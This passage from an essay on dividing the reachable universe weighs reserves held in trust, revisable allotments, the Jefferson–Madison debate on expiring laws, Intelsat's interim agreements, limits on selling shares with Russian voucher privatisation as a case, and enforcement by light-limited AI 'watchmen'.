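Holding a reserve reduces lock-in in proportion to the reserve's size. It would reduce lock-in more if the reserve went first to views that received too little in the early division. A reserve of about 29% could then bring one such view up to 30%, provided that no other view had a claim on the reserve.

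Support after reflection is hard to measure. A count held in a hundred years would reward movements that kept their members from changing their minds. Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's announcement, disagree about how common this would be. One doubts that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a few hundred years. Another replies that some believers will tell an AI to keep them faithful as soon as they can, and that the practice will spread. The rules could refuse to count anyone who had fixed their beliefs in this way, but a judge would have to distinguish them from people whose beliefs were simply stable.

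Some of the same commenters would rather estimate what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. A common objection is that a thousand years of reflection might turn a person into an alien whose wishes their present self has no reason to obey. One commenter suggests asking what those later selves would do if they were trying to help the present one, and acting only where many simulated versions agree. He concedes that he cannot yet explain the idea in a paragraph that an ordinary reader would recognise as fair. That is a serious problem for a treaty clause, although the negotiators could create the reserve before settling the method.

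A trust would hold the reserve for beings who have no share now, such as future people and digital minds. Space law offers a loose precedent by describing space as "the province of all mankind". Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) interprets this phrase as a commitment to collective and future interests. It also traces SpaceX's dominance in orbit to a long American campaign of deregulation. The principle had no trustee to defend it and evidently did little to prevent that dominance, so the reserve's beneficiaries would need trustees with the power to block attempts to take from it.

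The trust is the most direct remedy for exclusion, and it lets the world postpone the question of whether digital minds matter without deciding it against them. But it has to be large. In the earlier example of eight billion humans and 72 billion digital minds, if humans divided 60% of the galaxies and digital minds later received the other 40%, each human would own 13.5 times as much as each digital mind. Equal shares would require a reserve of 90%. A trust also wouldn't stop owners from misusing what they already have.

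Releasing the reserve in instalments corrects a bad division only if the later instalments change who can receive a share or which values count, and a powerful claimant has reason to resist either change. If the second and third instalments go out by the same rule as the first, to the same people or whoever has bought them out, the delay only gives the owners time to think, which a launch ban could also have given them. If claimants expect nothing from the reserve, they will leave only the model's 4% or 42%, and even a well-run trust could then correct only part of the original mistake.

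## Allotments that can be revised

The other compromise, besides holding part of the universe in reserve, is to divide all of it now on terms the claimants can change later. Every galaxy then has an owner, so there is no unassigned territory to fight over. If the claimants realise after fifty years that they left out digital minds or permitted something monstrous, they can correct the mistake. But they agreed not to race because their shares were guaranteed, and the guarantee is weaker if other people can change those shares.

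### How a power of revision brings back the race

Suppose the leader in the two-claimant model values galaxies in proportion to their number and has a 60% chance of winning a race that would destroy 20% of the prize. Racing would give it 48% of the galaxies on average, so it needs at least that much from a treaty, and a treaty that gives it half leaves little room for revision. If a later review could reduce its share, the leader will sign only if it expects to lose, on average, no more than 4% of that share. It would accept either a guaranteed 4% cut or a 4% chance of losing everything.

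A leader with diminishing returns will put up with much more, but how much then depends on the form of the loss. The table is for a leader who has a 60% chance of winning, starts with half of the galaxies and expects no gains from the review. In the last row, a leader who loses everything keeps one unit out of 10,000, as in Forethought's example.

| How the leader values galaxies | Largest certain cut it would accept | Largest chance of losing everything it would accept |
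|---|---|---|
| Proportionally, 20% destroyed in a race | 4% | 4% |
| By their square root, 20% destroyed | 42% | 24% |
| By their logarithm, nothing destroyed | 95% | 35% |

If the leader values galaxies by the square root of their number, a certain cut of 42% is no worse for it than a 24% chance of losing them all, yet the cut frees 42% of its galaxies instead of an average of 24%. A treaty that limits how much any one holder can lose can therefore allow more correction for the same loss of reassurance.

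Holders who fear the review also have a reason to launch before it. Under defence dominance, an owner who has already settled and fortified a galaxy can ignore an order to give it up. A revisable treaty therefore needs a launch ban that lasts at least until the review. If the review's outcome depends on bargaining power, everyone also has a reason to build up power beforehand, as they would before a first division.

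### Size, holder, uses and duration

A review could change four things about an allotment, and they frighten holders to different degrees.

| What can change | A mistake it could correct | Worst case for the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The treaty left out digital minds | A smaller share, down to any agreed minimum |
| Holder | The owner turns out to be a tyrant | Total loss |
| Permitted uses | The signatories failed to recognise a form of cruelty | A galaxy that she may not use for what she values |
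| Duration | Any of these | Total loss on a known date, unless others agree to renew |

Changing the size of shares is the direct remedy for exclusion, but a full remedy may take more from holders than they will accept. If eight billion people own everything and 72 billion digital minds later receive equal shares, each person loses 90% of her galaxies. A leader with 60% odds that expected its own share to fall this much would sign only if it held the logarithmic values in the last row of the first table. A minimum share would reassure holders but limit how much of the mistake the review could correct.

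Replacing the holder is the harshest kind of revision. It may seem justified if the division gives galaxies to an autocracy, since one dictator could end up ruling unimaginably many people who never had a say. But a dictator who expects to be replaced has less reason to accept the treaty, and his launches are among those it most needs to prevent. A forfeiture clause would also tempt his neighbours to accuse him of crimes if they stood to receive his galaxies. Giving forfeited galaxies to the people who live in them would remove that temptation, but he would still fear losing them. Guaranteeing a right to emigrate from the start would protect his subjects while letting him keep his galaxies.

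A time limit on every allotment allows the most thorough correction, because all of them can be revised when the term ends. It also combines the risks of the other kinds of revision, and every holder faces those risks on the same day.

### Guaranteeing the size and revising the uses

Revisable allotments seem to stay most reassuring when each holder's share is permanent and only the rules of use can change. Claimants race for larger shares, and a new rule about use does not transfer one claimant's galaxies to another. If the rule applies to everyone, no rival gains territory by proposing it. A later ban on some form of cruelty would also take nothing away from an owner who never wanted to be cruel.

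The American Constitution contains a guarantee of this kind. Article V lets the states amend almost anything, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. This reassured small states that feared the large ones. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, and today California has more than 60 times as many as Wyoming, but every state still has two senators. The clause helped hold the union together, and it has also preserved a bargain that few people would propose now.

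The objection to revising how shares may be used is that new restrictions can destroy a share's value. In 1986 the developer David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, where he planned to build houses. Two years later the state banned building there, though Lucas still owned the land. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state that removes all economically beneficial use of land must generally pay the owner, unless existing law already forbade the use.

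A claimant has less to fear from a review if many different uses of her share would satisfy her. Someone who wants a comfortable life has thousands of alternatives if a review forbids one use, but a movement that wants only temples would lose everything if the review banned them. If the movement sees a 10% chance of a ban, the guarantee of size is worth 10% less to it, which is a bigger loss than the proportional leader in the model will accept. The compromise therefore works worst for single-minded claimants, who are already the hardest to satisfy with a share.

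The treaty could allow new rules only on grounds of cruelty or danger to others, and could require a large majority to pass them. It could also compensate owners, perhaps with extra galaxies from a small reserve, though compensation is a poor response to a newly recognised wrong. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament granted £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The payment made abolition easier to pass. A treaty that guaranteed compensation for every forbidden use would require the same bargain each time moral thinking improved, and would invite extortion.

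Somebody would also have to decide what counts as cruelty. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers says that future AIs may be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all such problems and that people should mostly leave these questions to them. He agrees that this competence may be very hard to achieve and may not develop by default. If it doesn't develop, the majority at the review will interpret the grounds for revision however it wants, which is what a cautious claimant fears.

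### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson argued for time limits in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789. He reasoned that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it, so a generation can bind only itself. To work out how long a generation lasts, he used the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon and calculated that half of all people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should lapse after that time.

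Jefferson anticipated the objection that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that repeal is much harder than it looks, because factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them and every proposal meets obstacles. A law with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win the argument again, so its beneficiaries can't keep it just by blocking a vote on repeal. Under a 19-year limit, the great powers' division of 1700 would have come up for renewal in 1719 and, for the fifteenth time, in 1985.

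Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790) that the plan would make property insecure. Unless new laws were passed in time, most property rights would lapse with the old ones, and those who wanted to restore the old distribution would struggle violently with those who wanted a new one. Even the possibility of this would lower the value of property, more so as the date approached. The uncertainty would also discourage steady work and favour the shrewd and enterprising. Madison also thought that the living owe something for improvements the dead made, and that some debts, such as those for repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He preferred to treat silence as consent, so that a law stays in force until people object.

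By Madison's argument, dividing galaxies under an agreement with an expiry date would lead to a race that grows more intense as that date approaches. His view prevailed in the United States. The Constitution has no expiry date, and although Jefferson had suggested a 19-year term for copyrights and patents, Congress kept to 14 years in 1790. Automatic expiry is a poor way to attract claimants who sign because they want security, since it appeals mainly to those who expect better terms next time.

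Jefferson's formula would also give strange results in the future that a division has to govern. If medicine ended ageing and only one adult in 10,000 died each year, half of the signatories would still be alive after about 6,900 years. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that a law's term could instead depend on how much computation has taken place, which would allow for minds that think much faster than humans. But then whoever owned the most computers could make the law expire sooner.

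### Intelsat's interim agreements

A promise of revision can also persuade a reluctant party to sign, if that party expects to gain from the revision. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes this happening with communications satellites. In 1964 the United States had a large technological lead. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but knew they couldn't build one. The interim agreements gave the Americans 60.1% of the votes and made an American company, COMSAT, the manager. In return, the Americans promised to negotiate a permanent settlement later, when everybody expected their lead to be smaller. The Americans accepted these terms because they cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of a satellite type that could serve the whole world.

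Under the definitive agreements of 1973, the United States, the strongest member, kept its promise and gave up its majority. The agreements capped its vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT after a transition.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) shows how the negotiators dealt with the dangers that worried Madison. The parties aimed to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970. They missed that date by three years, but the interim terms stayed in effect until the permanent ones replaced them. Any permanent settlement also had to safeguard the members' investments, so the first investors knew that a review could not wipe them out.

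New members could join, and the shares of existing members shrank in proportion to make room. But newcomers together could take no more than 17%, so a founder with a tenth of the system would keep at least 8.3%. A treaty on galaxies could reassure its founders by limiting dilution in the same way, but this would also preserve most of their original advantage. If the 72 billion digital minds shared 17% of the galaxies, each human would own about 44 times as much as each digital mind.

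Voting rules dealt with the danger of a veto. On 14 important matters, the Americans needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so on those matters the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it forever. A review of allotments could use a similar rule that slowly lowers the majority needed for a change.

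The case is a limited precedent for two reasons. First, all the parties expected American dominance to decline, so the weaker members could safely wait. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make a similar deal over AGI if it expects its dominance to grow. Second, a lead in satellites could not make the other members powerless, whereas the leader in an interim division of the galaxies might use its early control to become strong enough to ignore the renegotiation. The weaker claimants should accept interim terms only if some limit on the leader's growth, such as a cap on its use of the Sun's energy, holds until the review.

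MacAskill has since drawn heavily on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a proposal that avoids locking in major decisions where possible. He thinks temporary commitments make most sense for decisions that nobody yet has the wisdom to make well, such as how to use space resources.

### Whether owners may sell

Owners can also revise a division by selling their shares. Suppose a treaty gives everyone an equal share, so the richest tenth of humanity starts with a tenth of the galaxies. If everyone else then sells them half of what they own, the richest tenth ends up with 55%. Whoever happened to be rich in the decade of the sale would then decide what happens in most of the reachable universe.

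Opponents of free sale therefore want shares to be inalienable, which means that owners can't sell them, pledge them as security for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. Many countries already forbid the sale of organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. Opponents would add galaxies to this list because energy could extend life. A second mansion adds little to the first, but a digital mind with twice as much energy might live twice as long. Someone who sold a galaxy cheaply in a hard year would give up most of her possible future.

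In Russia's voucher privatisation, control became concentrated even though most people did not sell their vouchers. The case is usually cited as a warning that cheap sales put a few owners in control. About 144 million people received vouchers with a face value of roughly $25, to use before 1 July 1994, and millions sold them for cash at street kiosks as prices soared, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. But The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* reported shortly before the deadline that only 30% had sold, according to a poll. Another 46% had invested their vouchers in companies or investment funds, and the remaining 24% had given them away or done nothing with them, as The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* reported.

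Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, explain part of the failure. The three legal scholars had supported rapid privatisation, but came to think that unless a country already has good institutions to prevent it, the result is massive self-dealing, in which managers and controlling shareholders enrich themselves at the company's expense. Small shareholders could do little about it. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 of the funds that had collected people's vouchers. These funds held shares in about 5,000 companies but had little influence because insiders dominated the firms.

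The book chapter *Implementation of privatization after 1994* adds that the public came to blame vouchers for the results of a separate policy, loans for shares. Starting in 1995, the government borrowed from banks against stakes in some of its most valuable companies, and the banks acquired the stakes when it did not repay. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) confirms that a small group of tycoons came to control a substantial part of the economy. It also finds that these tycoons seem to have run their firms more efficiently than other Russian owners did.

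The Russian case therefore supports the fear of concentration more than it supports a ban on selling. A ban would have protected the 30% who sold, but not the 46% who invested and then found that insiders controlled what they owned. Galaxy owners could face the same problem, because hardly anyone will be able to manage a galaxy alone, and an owner who relies on a company's machines to develop hers may find that the company makes all the decisions. An inalienable title is worth little to an owner who can't replace the company managing her galaxy.

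A complete ban would also block moral trade. In the example of the layered cosmos, each side would be stuck with half of every region, which it values only about half as much as the whole of the region it prefers. A better rule might let owners exchange galaxies and star systems for one another but not for money or property on Earth. Anna could still swap her distant galaxies for one of Ben's nearby systems, but a billionaire couldn't buy either with cash.

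People would try to evade this rule, for instance by secretly selling promises to use a galaxy as the buyer wished. But few buyers would pay much for a promise that no court or machine would enforce. The rule wouldn't protect Anna if she came to regret her swap fifty years later. A waiting period before the first exchange would help, and it would do little harm while a launch ban kept everyone at home.

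### Orders that travel no faster than light

All four kinds of revision become much harder once probes leave, because no order can travel faster than light. If a probe moves at 99% of light speed, an order sent T years after its launch catches up with it 100T years after the launch, so an order sent a century late arrives after 10,000 years. If the review ends a million years after a probe left for Andromeda, the review's decision will reach a colony that has been growing for about 975,000 years and may be strong enough to refuse.

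Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, as they did by ship between England and Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to Andromeda would take ten million times as long, and punishing a disobedient colony there would take longer still. The probe therefore has to carry both the rules and the means to enforce them.

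Forethought's nightwatchman proposal of August 2026 is partly a way to make allotments revisable. The watchman AIs would accept new rules after a vote, and each would start to enforce them when the news arrived. Forethought leaves open who should vote and how. If the electorate included settlers a billion light years away, collecting their votes would take at least a billion years, and sending them the result would take at least another billion. If only people near the Sun could vote, the settlers would live under the laws of a distant government they could never influence.

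Forethought admits that its own plan is a lock-in event. It warns that a code that covers too much and is too hard to update could stop moral and social progress. If the code covers too little or is too easy to update, people will find ways around it or rewrite it for their own purposes. The stakes are higher than in the earlier tension between revision and reassurance, because whoever gained control of the updates could command an unbeatable force in every settled galaxy. Forethought therefore wants the final version of the code, if there ever is one, to wait for careful reflection.

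As with a reserve, the designers could reduce this danger by limiting what an update can do. If watchmen accepted new rules about cruelty but refused any order to transfer a galaxy, a usurper on Earth could not use them to take everyone's property. But the size and holder of each allotment would then become permanent at launch. People would have to discover any mistake in them, including the exclusion of digital minds, while the owners were still at home and could renegotiate on interim terms.

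Even the rules on how allotments may be used would eventually stop changing, because cosmic expansion will cut distant settlements off from all messages. Forethought suggests that the watchmen might switch themselves off at that point, since a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. The inhabitants would then be free to govern themselves, but nothing would protect the victims of a cruel owner.
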